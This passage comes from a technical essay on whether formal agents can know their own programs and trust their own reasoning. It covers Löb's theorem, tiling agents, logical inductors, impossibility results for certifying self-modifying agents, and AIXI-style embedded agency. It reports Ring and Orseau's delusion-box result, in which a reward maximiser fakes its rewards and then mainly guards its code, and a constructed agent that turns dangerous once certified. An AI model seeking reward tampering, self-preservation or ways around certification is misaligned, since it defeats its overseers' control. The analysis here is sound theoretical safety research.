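1. For each number n, write down a set of axioms Σ(n). It contains arithmetic, the assumptions about K except truthfulness, and a statement that the agent knows exactly what program n lists. It also states that the agent knows each of these axioms.
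2. A computer can derive every consequence of Σ(n), so some program f(n) lists them all. A further program can compute f(n) from n.
3. By the recursion theorem, there is an n for which programs n and f(n) list the same sentences.
4. For that n, let the agent know exactly the consequences of Σ(n). Program n lists those consequences, so the agent's axiom about its own program is true.

The other axioms are true as well, so everything the agent knows is true. It just can't know this about itself.

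According to Koellner, Gödel had described the same choice in conversation with the logician Hao Wang. If some computer is equivalent to our mathematical intuition, then either we don't know its exact specification or we don't know that it works correctly.

Carlson's agent cannot prove things about itself that depend on its exact program. If it proves that program e never lists a certain sentence, it can't turn this into a proof about itself, even if e is its own program. But Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, points out that only mathematical certainty is out of reach, and that the agent might have very good inductive evidence that e is its program. It could compare the program's text with its memories, for example, and become 99.9% confident, which seems enough for most purposes.

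Alexander's agent can apply anything it proves about program n to itself, so if it proves that n lists φ, it can infer that it knows φ. But by Löb's theorem, it accepts "if I know φ, then φ" only for sentences it already knows. It can't even rule out that it will one day prove 0 = 1, although it never will. This limit seems more serious for an agent that plans ahead, because it can't commit in advance to relying on whatever its program proves later.

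An agent can know more about a different machine than about itself. Alexander also describes a hierarchy of machines in which each machine knows every machine's exact program, including its own, and knows that every machine below it is truthful. A host could therefore know its guest's program and also know that the guest is truthful, even though the guest couldn't know both about itself. The hierarchy can't go down forever, at least if the machines know some basic facts about computable ordinals.

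### Finding an agent in a model of the world

An agent that has its own program text could also look for itself in a description of the world. If we describe the agent as a Turing machine A and the world as a larger Turing machine M, we need a test for whether M contains A.

Engineers who verify software often compare two machines by matching their states, which suggests a first test. A's starting state must match some state of M. Whenever A can read a symbol, write a symbol, move and enter a new state, the matching state of M must allow the same read, write and move, and lead to a state that matches A's new one. A computer can quickly find such a matching if one exists. But the test requires the copy of A inside M to run without a pause, so it misses any agent in a world where other things happen between the agent's steps.

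A looser test allows M to pass through other states before it reaches the next matching one. Other events can then occur between the agent's steps, and they can interrupt or destroy the agent. But the test requires only that *some* route lead to the next matching state, so M can pass even if it never takes that route.

A small example shows how badly the looser test can fail. Suppose both machines use two symbols and can move left, move right or stay put. A state then has six possible responses to a 0 and six to a 1, so there are 36 combinations. Suppose also that M has one state for each combination, arranged in a ring, and always goes to the next state, whatever it reads. Every state of A has a partner in M with the same responses, and there is a route from any state of M to any other. The looser test therefore finds every possible agent in M, even though M only cycles through its states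 in a fixed order.

The stricter test has the opposite problem. Turing's universal machine emulates A by reading A's rules from its tape, so those rules needn't appear among the machine's own. The test would generally miss an agent emulated this way.

Both tests compare the machines' rules when they should compare what happens as the machines run. Wolpert and Korbel's definition of emulation suggests a better criterion: M contains A if M, starting from its actual initial state, passes through states that encode A's trace in the right order. This criterion covers universal machines, and the ring would meet it only if the encoding itself performed A's computation. But no procedure can always decide whether M meets the criterion, because M might start running A only after some other program halts. We can confirm that part of A's trace occurs by running M until it does, but we can't always show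 that it never occurs.

The agent might also occur in M in a rewritten form. If every machine that computes the same function as A counts as the agent, Rice's theorem again rules out a general test. A vast table of stored replies would also count as the agent if it gave the same outputs.

Even a perfect test would only find A. If a host has given the agent a false text, the agent will search for the wrong program. If M contains two copies of A, the test won't show which one is the agent.

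### Agents with finite resources

Reinhardt, Carlson and Alexander consider agents that know every logical consequence of what they know. Koellner points out that most logical truths have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, so no real agent could read them. Benacerraf also notes that any actual person produces only a finite number of proofs.

Without this idealisation, an agent can sometimes state its own program and its own consistency. Using Kleene's method, we can write a program P that prints "2 + 2 = 4" and "Program P never prints 0 = 1", then stops. The second sentence contains P's full text in place of the letter P. Both sentences are true. Gödel's second theorem doesn't apply because P doesn't print everything that follows from them.

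A finite version of Alexander's proof can still apply to a bounded agent that does draw conclusions. Suppose the agent accepts that e is its program and that everything it prints in its first trillion steps is true. Let G be the sentence "Program e does not print G in its first trillion steps." If the agent printed G in that time, G would be true, so the agent would not have printed it. The agent can therefore prove G in a few lines. If it prints whatever it proves, it will print G well within the trillion steps. That makes G false, so at least one of the two claims the agent accepted was wrong.

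A bounded agent, unlike the idealised one, can avoid this by not printing G. G is then true, and anyone with enough time can confirm it by running e for a trillion steps. A bounded agent can therefore be right about both its program and its reliability, as long as it doesn't print everything it can easily prove.

An agent's program might also be too long for the agent to read in its lifetime. The agent would then have to rely on partial evidence, such as whether the parts it has read correctly predict what it remembers doing.

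## Can an agent prove its own reasoning sound?

Alexander's machine can prove which program it is, but it can't prove that everything the program lists is true. This limit comes from two theorems that apply to any reasoner capable of basic arithmetic, one about consistency (never proving a contradiction) and one about soundness (proving only truths).

### From Gödel's second theorem to Löb's

Let T be the axioms and rules of inference an agent reasons with. Proofs are strings, so we can number them as Turing numbered programs. "T proves 0 = 1" then becomes a claim that a number with a certain checkable property exists, and T can express that claim. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T can't prove the sentence stating its own consistency if T is consistent, includes basic arithmetic and has axioms that a program can list. Benacerraf used this theorem in rebuilding Lucas's argument.

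Even if an agent's theory proved its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one stating that it is consistent. Löb's theorem is a bigger problem for an agent because it also affects ordinary conclusions.

Write □P for "T proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P. The derivation uses three facts about proofs:

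- If T proves A, then T proves □A, because T can check any finite proof.
- T proves that if □(A → B) and □A, then □B, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of B.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first fact carried out inside T.

The proof also needs a sentence L that states "if this sentence is provable, then P". We can build L with the same kind of self-reference that Kleene used for programs, so T proves that L is equivalent to □L → P.

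1. Suppose T proves □P → P.
2. T proves L → (□L → P), because that is what L states.
3. By the first fact, T proves that the sentence in step 2 is provable. Using the second fact twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By the third fact, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3, this gives □L → □P.
5. Steps 1 and 4 give □L → P.
6. This is what L states, so T proves L.
7. By the first fact, T proves □L.
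8. Steps 5 and 7 give P.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which P is "0 = 1". T can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so within T the statement "T never proves 0 = 1" is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If T proved either statement, it would also prove 0 = 1.

A consistent agent therefore can't prove, for every statement P, that if it proves P, then P is true. It can prove this only for statements it can already prove. The agent may still be sound, and it may be reasonable for it to act as though it is, but it needs a basis for that trust other than its own proofs.

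### When a copy has found the proof

Suppose a host runs two identical guests and tells the first that the second has proved Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose the first guest also knows that the report is true. It knows that its copy accepts only what T proves, so it can conclude that T proves the conjecture. To infer the conjecture from this, it needs □P → P, where P is the conjecture. By Löb's theorem, it can prove that implication only if it can prove P.

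Since the report is true, a proof exists, and the first guest could eventually find it by searching, but it would then no longer need the report. It lacks a general rule, available before any search, that whatever its copy proves is true. This matters to a bounded agent because the copy may have searched for years. The easiest remedy is for the copy to send its proof. Checking a proof is usually much faster than finding one, and afterwards the first guest has its own proof of the conjecture.

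The guest could also adopt the missing rule as a new axiom. Its theory would then be stronger than T, and it could rely on anything T proves. But if the copy adopted the same rule, both would use the stronger theory, and neither could prove that the stronger theory's conclusions are true.

### Agents that build their successors

An agent that designs its own replacement faces the same problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. The paper's basic agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Building a successor is an action, so the agent has to prove that the successor's actions will achieve the goal too.

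An agent usually can't verify its successor's actions by predicting each one, especially if the successor is cleverer. It has to argue in general terms that the successor will act only if it has proved that the action achieves the goal, and that the action will therefore achieve the goal. The step from the successor's proof to the truth of what it proved is □P → P, where □ refers to provability in the successor's theory. If both agents use the same theory, Löb's theorem blocks this step. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this failure the Löbian obstacle.

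The argument does work if the successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus, for every sentence P, the axiom "if T₀ proves P, then P". T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, which can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 generations, the latest agent uses T₀ and can't approve a successor this way. Each agent can also prove less than its parent, which is undesirable for self-improvement. Starting at an infinite level doesn't prevent the decline, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

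Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical constructions that avoid this decline, but considered the puzzle only partly solved. The obstacle also applies only to agents that demand proof. An agent could build a successor because it was 99% confident in it, just as people rely on colleagues without proof.

### Ruling out short contradictions

A bounded agent may only need to know that no contradiction in T has a proof short enough for the agent to find, rather than that T will never lead to a contradiction. For any particular length n, a proof in T can settle this by checking every string of up to n symbols. But with 20 symbols and n = 100, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings to check.

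In 1986 Pavel Pudlák showed that much shorter proofs exist. Tarski's theorem prevents T from defining truth for all of its own sentences, but T can define truth for sentences up to a given length, and a proof of n symbols contains no sentence longer than n. T can therefore prove that every axiom up to that length is true, that its rules lead only from truths to truths, and hence that no proof of n symbols ends in 0 = 1. This argument's length grows only as a fixed power of n. Pudlák later reduced it to a constant multiple of n for a large class of theories, and proved that it can't grow much more slowly than that.

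Suppose the constant is 100. An agent that can write a million symbols could prove that no contradiction has a proof of 10,000 symbols or fewer. The same method shows that any sentence with a proof that short is true, so the agent could accept its copy's short proofs without seeing them. This saves no work for a single report, since reading 10,000 symbols is easier than writing a million, but the agent can reuse most of the argument for later reports.

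In this example, the agent's own proofs may be 100 times longer than those the guarantee covers. The guarantee also depends on T's axioms, because T would prove that it contained no short contradictions even if it were inconsistent.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Pudlák's method requires a separate proof for each n. In 2016 Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that explains why a single proof can't cover them all. Let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k symbols, and let P(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose T proves, as one theorem, that for every sufficiently large k,

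□_f(k) P(k) → P(k).

If the limit f(k) grows sufficiently faster than log k, T proves P(k) for every sufficiently large k. Let P(k) be "0 = 1" for every k. If T proved, as a single theorem, that no proof within any of these limits ends in a contradiction, T would prove 0 = 1.

Critch also used the theorem to show that two programs can cooperate even when each one's choice depends on the other's. Suppose the programs can read each other's source code, and each must either cooperate or defect. Each searches for a proof of up to k symbols that the other will cooperate, and cooperates only if it finds one. If "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both would find it and cooperate. This satisfies the assumption of Critch's theorem, so the programs do cooperate when k is large enough.

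A bounded agent can sometimes prove how a copy of itself will behave without proving that the copy's reasoning is sound. The agent needs the copy's true program text and a search limit above a threshold that may be large.

### Weaker arithmetic

Dan Willard found theories that do prove their own consistency, and published the first in 1993. Each theory has an axiom stating that no contradiction follows from the theory's axioms, including this one. Self-reference makes such an axiom possible, just as it let Alexander's machine have an axiom about its own program. Adding such an axiom to ordinary arithmetic would create a contradiction. Willard's theories avoid this because they can't prove that every two numbers have a product.

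These theories can still verify particular products, such as 83 × 97 = 8,051, by expressing them in terms of division. But they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product, which limits how quickly they can show that large numbers exist. Starting from 2, ten doublings produce a number with 12 binary digits, while ten squarings produce one with 1,025. Gödel's argument requires T to prove that numbers encoding very long proofs exist, and these numbers grow too quickly for a theory limited to addition.

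The versions that keep addition also restrict the consistency statement to proofs that never establish a lemma and then use it. Such proofs can be enormously longer than ordinary ones. A bounded agent that used one of these theories could prove its own consistency in one line by citing the axiom, but the reason to believe the axiom is Willard's argument, which he carried out in ordinary mathematics.

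Even then, the agent would have proved its reasoning consistent, not sound. For example, if we add "T is inconsistent" to a consistent theory T, the enlarged theory is still consistent by Gödel's second theorem, but the new axiom is false.

### Trust by degrees

Löb's theorem depends on proof being all or nothing. Its derivation uses the fact that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable. This fails if we replace "provable" with "at least 99% probable", because B may be only 98% probable when A → B and A are each 99% probable. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

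Scott Garrabrant and colleagues gave probabilistic self-trust a precise form in 2016 with logical inductors. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities every day, indefinitely. We can treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The algorithm must set its prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept underpricing truths that fit a simple pattern, some trader could keep profiting by buying bets on them.

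Garrabrant and colleagues derived the following from that requirement. Let Pₙ(φ) be the probability of φ on day n, and let f(n) be a later day. Then, roughly,

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≳ p.

If the inductor supposes that it will later assign φ a probability above 90%, its probability for φ today is at least about 90%. The symbol ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The exact theorem replaces "greater than p" with a condition that changes gradually near p, because a sentence about its own future probability could otherwise cause a paradox.

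For any computable function f, the inductor also becomes nearly certain by day n that T has no proof of a contradiction up to f(n) symbols long, even if that is far longer than it could check by then. But its probability that T has no contradiction at any length stays below 1 even in the limit, so this doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem.

These guarantees are asymptotic. An algorithm that gave absurd probabilities for its first trillion days and then copied a logical inductor's prices would still count as a logical inductor. The known algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable reasoner can trust its future self without contradiction, but their result gives a bounded agent no assurance about its beliefs on any particular day.

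### Tiling without proofs

In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski described tiling as the question of when one intelligence can trust another. In *Understanding Trust*, an agent trusts its later self if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify that self. This standard is less demanding than proving that the later self's conclusions are true.

The agents in this work follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action one would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation one is in. In one version, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. The tiling theorem for this version assumes that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, not on how it reasons. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and earns the same payoff,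 so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet. They then consider a version that chooses each response separately, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or green button twice and forgets the first press before the second. It receives $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% confident that its other press is red, pressing red is worth $4 on average and pressing green $2. It may therefore choose red both times, even though pressing green twice would earn more.

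The theorem for this version assumes that such traps don't occur, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They propose several narrower assumptions instead. One is roughly that the agent expects "whichever action this calculation recommends" to do at least as well as any action it could name. *Tiling Without Omniscience* points out that their result also requires logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No bounded agent does, and the paper attempts to weaken this requirement.

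Emulation could also undermine the assumption about payoffs. A host can read its guest's program and reward or punish the guest for how it reasons, even if its actions stay the same. The guest might then have good reason to rewrite itself.

### Certifying agents that change

Four papers from 2026 examine whether an automatic procedure could certify agents that rewrite themselves or run other programs. They rely mainly on self-reference and the halting problem, and two have titles that overstate their results.

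In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a gate that takes an agent's current program and a proposed replacement, and must accept or reject the replacement. The replacement counts as an improvement if it outputs 1 on input 0 and the current program doesn't. They prove that no gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, one can write a replacement that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. They also prove that no search procedure can find an improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list.

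Each gate fails on a replacement built specifically for it, and a different gate could judge that replacement correctly. A gate can also avoid false acceptances by requiring a proof that the replacement is better, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a "Gödel machine". Moser and colleagues prove that such a gate must miss infinitely many real improvements. They call it sound by construction, which assumes that its proof system is sound. An agent that reasons with the same system can't prove that assumption.

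A time limit on tests and a finite list of proposals remove the impossibility, because the gate can run every candidate until the limit. A replacement that ran the gate on itself would exceed the limit. But Moser and colleagues show that the time limit can lead the gate to accept revisions that reduce what a program can solve. Suppose a program must solve six tasks, and its score is the number it solves within the limit. The first version can solve all six, but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each revision solves one more task within the limit but can no longer solve one of the others. After three revisions, the score has risen to 3, but the program can solve only three of the six tasks.

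Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, study agents that ask a computer to run programs for them. One simple agent runs a harmless program on its input and, if that program halts, runs a dangerous one. If the harmless program is a universal machine, no algorithm can decide for every input whether the agent will do something dangerous, even though the agent is fixed and its code is known. They prove a similar result for a single input and all possible agents.

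Any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent will fail to certify some safe agent. One such agent repeatedly runs the method on itself for a limited number of steps. It does something harmless unless the method has certified it, in which case it does something dangerous. A correct method can never certify this agent, so the agent stays harmless. Anyone who knows that the method is correct can therefore prove the agent safe, even though the method can't certify it.

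Franco and Gershenson acknowledge that someone might be able to prove a single agent safe, so their title goes too far. Safety also becomes decidable if we limit running time, stored values and the length of the agent's record, as long as an algorithm can recognise the dangerous programs, but it may still be hard to check. If the record holds 10 entries with 1,000 possible values each, a verifier that can only observe how the agent responds to records may need about 10³⁰ observations. Reading the code can help, but for some fixed agents the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

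In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safety property survives an agent's next self-modification. He fixes a rule for revising programs and assumes, among other things, that it makes at least one safe program unsafe. He applies Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether revision preserves its safety status. He accepts that one can check any single finite system, at least in principle.

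He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, which doesn't follow. Let "safe" mean that a program halts on every input. Suppose each revised program begins by running the old program on input 0. If the output is 0, the revised program loops forever. Otherwise, it runs the old program on the actual input and adds 1 to the result. This rule satisfies the theorem's assumptions. If the first program always outputs 1, the second always outputs 2, the third always outputs 3, and so on. The behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that every program in the series halts. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, which doesn't prevent a proof for this particular series.

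*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) considers when an agent that learns from a teacher can be certain it has learned enough. Suppose the agent knows that a hidden rule adds up some of a number's last three binary digits and outputs 1 if the total is odd and 0 if it is even. The teacher answers 0, 1 and 1 for the inputs 3, 5 and 6. Two rules fit these answers: "use the last two digits" and "use only the third digit from the end". They give different outputs for the input 1, so the agent can find the right one by asking the teacher about 1. It can then prove that it has the right rule for every number and no longer needs the teacher.

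Lu proves that no procedure can take any finite set of always-halting programs and list inputs guaranteed to distinguish the ones that behave differently. Suppose one program always outputs 0, and another outputs 1 on input t if some chosen machine halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. Running both programs on the listed inputs would show whether the machine ever halts, which no procedure can determine for every machine. Lu also notes that an agent that repeatedly revises itself, including its method of revision, still can't solve the halting problem, because the whole process amounts to one program.

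| Impossibility result | What is fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues, gate | The scoring rule and current program | All proposed replacements |
| Franco and Gershenson, first result | The agent | All inputs |
| Franco and Gershenson, second result | The input | All agents |
| Gumbau Mezquita | The revision rule and safety property | All programs |
| Lu, list of inputs | The number of candidate programs | All programs that always halt |

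Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a theory can prove about itself. A stronger theory can often prove facts about the theory that the theory itself can't. For example, a host that reasons with a strong enough theory, T₁, can prove that its guest's theory, T₀, is sound, even though the guest can't.

### From the program to the machine

Even if the host gives the guest this proof and the guest accepts the stronger axioms behind it, the proof covers only an abstract program and the conclusions that follow from its rules. It doesn't establish that any physical machine is following those rules. Demski and colleagues set this question aside in a footnote, treating the details of the hardware as unimportant as long as it runs the software faithfully.

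The soundness proof covers only statements that follow from T₀, and an interfering host can store one that does not. Suppose the guest has proved that 17 is prime and stored the result, and the host changes the stored line to "17 is not prime". The guest, still applying its rules correctly, proves again that 17 is prime and now has a contradiction. The soundness proof is still correct, because the altered line never followed from T₀. A guest that finds a contradiction therefore has to consider both that its axioms may be inconsistent and that the system running it may have departed from its program.

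Engineers can prove that a processor's design carries out each instruction correctly, but not that the physical chip matches the design, so a proof about the hardware still depends on the assumption that the two match.

The guest can therefore prove only that its conclusions are true *if* its host runs the program correctly. It cannot establish that the host does so by proving more theorems.

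## How do formal models place an agent inside its world?

An agent could learn about the system that runs it from experience, as it would learn about the weather. To do this, it needs hypotheses in which its own computation is an event in the world. The standard mathematical model of an ideal learner includes no such hypotheses, and most attempts to place an agent inside its world start by modifying that model.

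### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, interacts with its environment in turns. On turn t it takes an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It aims to maximize its total reward up to a final turn m. At the start it assumes only that some computer program produces the percepts.

AIXI considers every such program and gives a program p of ℓ(p) bits the weight 2^(−ℓ(p)), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. After each turn it discards the programs that would have produced different percepts. The total weight of the programs that fit a history is

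ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every p that outputs e₁…eₜ when it receives a₁…aₜ. AIXI then chooses

aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI multiplies the total reward in each possible future by that future's weight, adds up the results over all percepts, and assumes that it will take the best available action on every later turn. Suppose one turn remains and only two programs still fit AIXI's observations. In the 10-bit program, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives 0. In the 12-bit program, the left lever gives 0 and the right lever gives 3. The weights are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right lever 0.6, and AIXI pulls the left one.

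AIXI is dualistic partly because of the double bar in the formula. Every hypothesis takes the actions as given and produces only percepts. AIXI can therefore expect its robot arm to break, but it has no hypothesis in which someone tampers with the calculation that selects its next action. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that nothing that happens in the environment overwrites AIXI's policy.

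AIXI is also dualistic because its hypotheses are programs, and no program can compute AIXI's choices. Suppose a program could compute ξ's predictions. Then a slightly longer program, say of 20 bits, could compute which bit ξ considers more likely to come next and output the other one. Each such output would eliminate at least half of ξ's remaining weight, which belonged to programs that predicted the wrong bit. After 21 wrong predictions, less than 2⁻²⁰ would remain. But the contrary program would never have been wrong, so its weight of 2⁻²⁰ would still be there. This is a contradiction, so ξ's predictions can't be computable. AIXI's choices depend on those predictions and are even harder to compute.

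An environment program can contain a computable approximation of AIXI, but not AIXI itself. It can also contain a computer whose outputs always match AIXI's actions, by copying each action onto the computer's screen. AIXI would then mistake the computer producing its actions for a device that those actions control.

### Predicting actions along with percepts

An obvious repair is to let the hypotheses generate the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. They point out that researchers usually assumed without proof that it would fail.

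Joint AIXI gives weight to programs that produce the entire history, including its own actions, so those actions become evidence about which universe it is in. Suppose two universes remain possible, each with a probability of 50%. In the rich one, every button press pays $1 and the agent presses the green button 90% of the time. In the poor one, presses pay nothing and the agent presses green 10% of the time. The colour of the button never affects the payment, so AIXI would value both buttons at 50 cents. For Joint AIXI, pressing green is evidence that it is probably in the rich universe, so it values green at 90 cents and red at 10. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken.

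If every hypothesis instead paired an agent program with an independently chosen environment program, actions would carry no information about the environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that predictions under this assumption match AIXI's up to a constant factor.

Joint AIXI provably fails in about the simplest environment possible, where each percept repeats the action just taken, a pattern a person would notice within a few turns. AIXI gives this environment some positive weight, so the probability it assigns to a correct series of percepts never falls below a fixed positive level, however long the series. For joint AIXI, some series of actions makes this probability shrink to zero, because its predictor never stops assigning a substantial chance to a wrong percept.

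The proof that the predictor can fail lets an adversary choose the actions, and the resulting series is not computable. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce such a series. The failure also depends on the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol adding up to less than 1, which happens because some programs print part of a history and then run forever without printing anything more. If these probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor eventually learns any deterministic environment, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open.

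As is commonly claimed, AIXI has no hypothesis containing itself. Joint prediction fails only for one version of the predictor, and only for actions that joint AIXI might never take. Joint AIXI still does not fully solve the original problem. It can predict its actions, but because it, like AIXI, is harder to compute than its hypotheses, none of them contains the calculation that selects those actions.

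### When the world can rewrite the agent

In a series of papers from 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved parts of an AIXI-like agent into the environment one at a time. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) moved the code first. The environment stores the agent's program and can read or replace it after every turn, while an infinitely fast computer outside the environment executes whatever program is currently stored. This resembles a host that runs each of its guest's steps correctly but may edit the guest between steps.

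They also gave the agent a "delusion box", which lets it change its percepts before they arrive. An agent that maximises reward would set the box to show the highest reward on every turn. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds confident that the box exists. From then on its reward can fall only if something replaces its program, so it behaves like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. An agent that seeks knowledge behaves differently because it wants percepts that rule out hypotheses, and percepts it wrote itself rule out nothing about the world beyond the box. Ring and Orseau present these results as informal arguments, and the argument about survival covers a special case in which only two programs are possible.

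An agent in this position may also want to rewrite itself. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes offering an agent an enormous reward to turn itself into a program with only one default action. An agent that maximises reward should accept if the offer is genuine, but if the offer is false, it loses its ability to act and gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals. This result covers changes the agent chooses, but a host can change the agent without giving it a choice.

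In Orseau and Ring's *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), the environment can replace the agent's entire record of past actions and observations, but not its code. The agent can detect some forgeries by running its own policy on the recorded observations. If the record contains an action the agent wouldn't have taken, the record is false.

This test misses a lot of tampering. Suppose the environment lets the record grow by ten turns, deletes the last five, changes the final remaining observation, and repeats this. After 1,000 turns the agent remembers only about 500, and every action in its record is one it would have taken. A reliable watch would reveal the missing turns, but the environment could then forge records of the right length. Orseau and Ring argue that this works against an agent that seeks accurate predictions. Such an agent becomes predictable in a dull enough world,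 so the environment can work out what it would have done if it had observed only zeros or only ones, and switch its memory between the two resulting records.

They argue that a knowledge-seeking agent with a watch would be harder to fool and could accept only finitely many forgeries, because no computable environment can keep predicting its actions. They don't prove this, and they acknowledge that the environment might be able to turn a true record into a consistent false one without predicting anything.

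A bounded agent would not have this protection in any case. The knowledge-seeking agent is unpredictable because it is uncomputable, but a host can run a bounded guest's program on any observations. It can feed a copy of the guest ten years of invented observations, record the copy's actions, and write both into the guest's memory. The forged record will pass every check of the guest's actions against its program, because that program produced them.

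Orseau and Ring proved that randomness can be useful to an agent with unreliable memory. Suppose an environment resets the agent's memory to the same state after every turn without a reward. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from the one it took on turn 2, and nothing otherwise. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never gets a reward. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between two actions gets 1 about half the time. (Orseau and Ring give the average reward as one divided by the number of actions, which is right for two actions but too low for more. With ten actions, the average would be 0.9.) A host that supplied the coin tosses could take away this advantage too.

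An agent that knew its memory might be false would need to estimate how likely each environment was to have produced that memory. Orseau and Ring found that this leads to a regress. To choose an action, the agent has to predict what it will do later, but its later self won't know its own past and will have to reconstruct what the present self did. They break the regress by giving every possible series of past actions equal weight. They then add up, over all environments and all times, the weighted chance that the environment would have produced this memory at that time. Since time has no end, the sum is finite only if later times get less weight. The agent therefore concludes that it is probably early in its life, but only because the sum has to be finite. Orseau and Ring suggest that there may be no perfect way to assign these probabilities.

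### When the world runs the agent

In both of those models, an outside computer still does the agent's thinking. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it. Their environment computes the agent as well as storing it, which makes the environment a host in the full sense. Let πₜ be the agent's complete state at step t, and let ρ give the probability that the world turns its earlier states into πₜ. The value of the agent after a series of states is

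V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ[πₜ] ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × (γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)).

Here u measures how good the history is, and γₜ determines how much step t counts. The formula contains no actions or percepts, because these are changes that the world makes to the agent and its surroundings. It also needs no separate time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets. The only choice left is the initial program π₁, which has a fixed maximum length in bits. The best agent is the π₁ with the highest value.

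Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells, and some pattern inside the square is its "heart". The agent's utility is 1 for each step the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square might contain machinery that detects and deflects them. Nothing in the square has to represent the goal. After a few steps the agent may have drifted away from its original cells or merged with its surroundings, so nobody can say exactly where it ends.

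The model allows every kind of interference a host could carry out, because any change to the agent is another value of πₜ. Even when the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, for any agent there is an environment that recognises it, gives it no reward, and gives every other agent the maximum. So no agent, however clever, can do as well as every other agent in all environments.

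Because the model is so general, it contains very little about reasoning. Orseau and Ring admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", which stands for the universe. Wyeth and Hutter agree that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. The formula is also written from the point of view of a programmer who compares possible agents before switching one on. Orseau and Ring note that only the programmers make a genuine choice in it. The formula ranks agents by how well they do, but doesn't measure what any of them could find out about its host.

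They regard this as an advantage, because the best program will deal with self-reference exactly as much as is useful. In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) use a similar model of the world but restore explicit reasoning. Their agents approve a change to themselves only if they can prove something about its results, so they face the Löbian obstacle. Strengthening the agents' reasoning to avoid this obstacle can make that reasoning inconsistent, so that they approve terrible changes.

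*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also defines an embedded agent as an algorithm that a universal environment simulates step by step. It measures the agent's behaviour by the length of the shortest program that would produce the same inputs and outputs when run on the environment itself. The measure ties an agent's abilities to the world that runs it, but like Orseau and Ring's formula, it describes the agent from outside.

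### Reflective oracles

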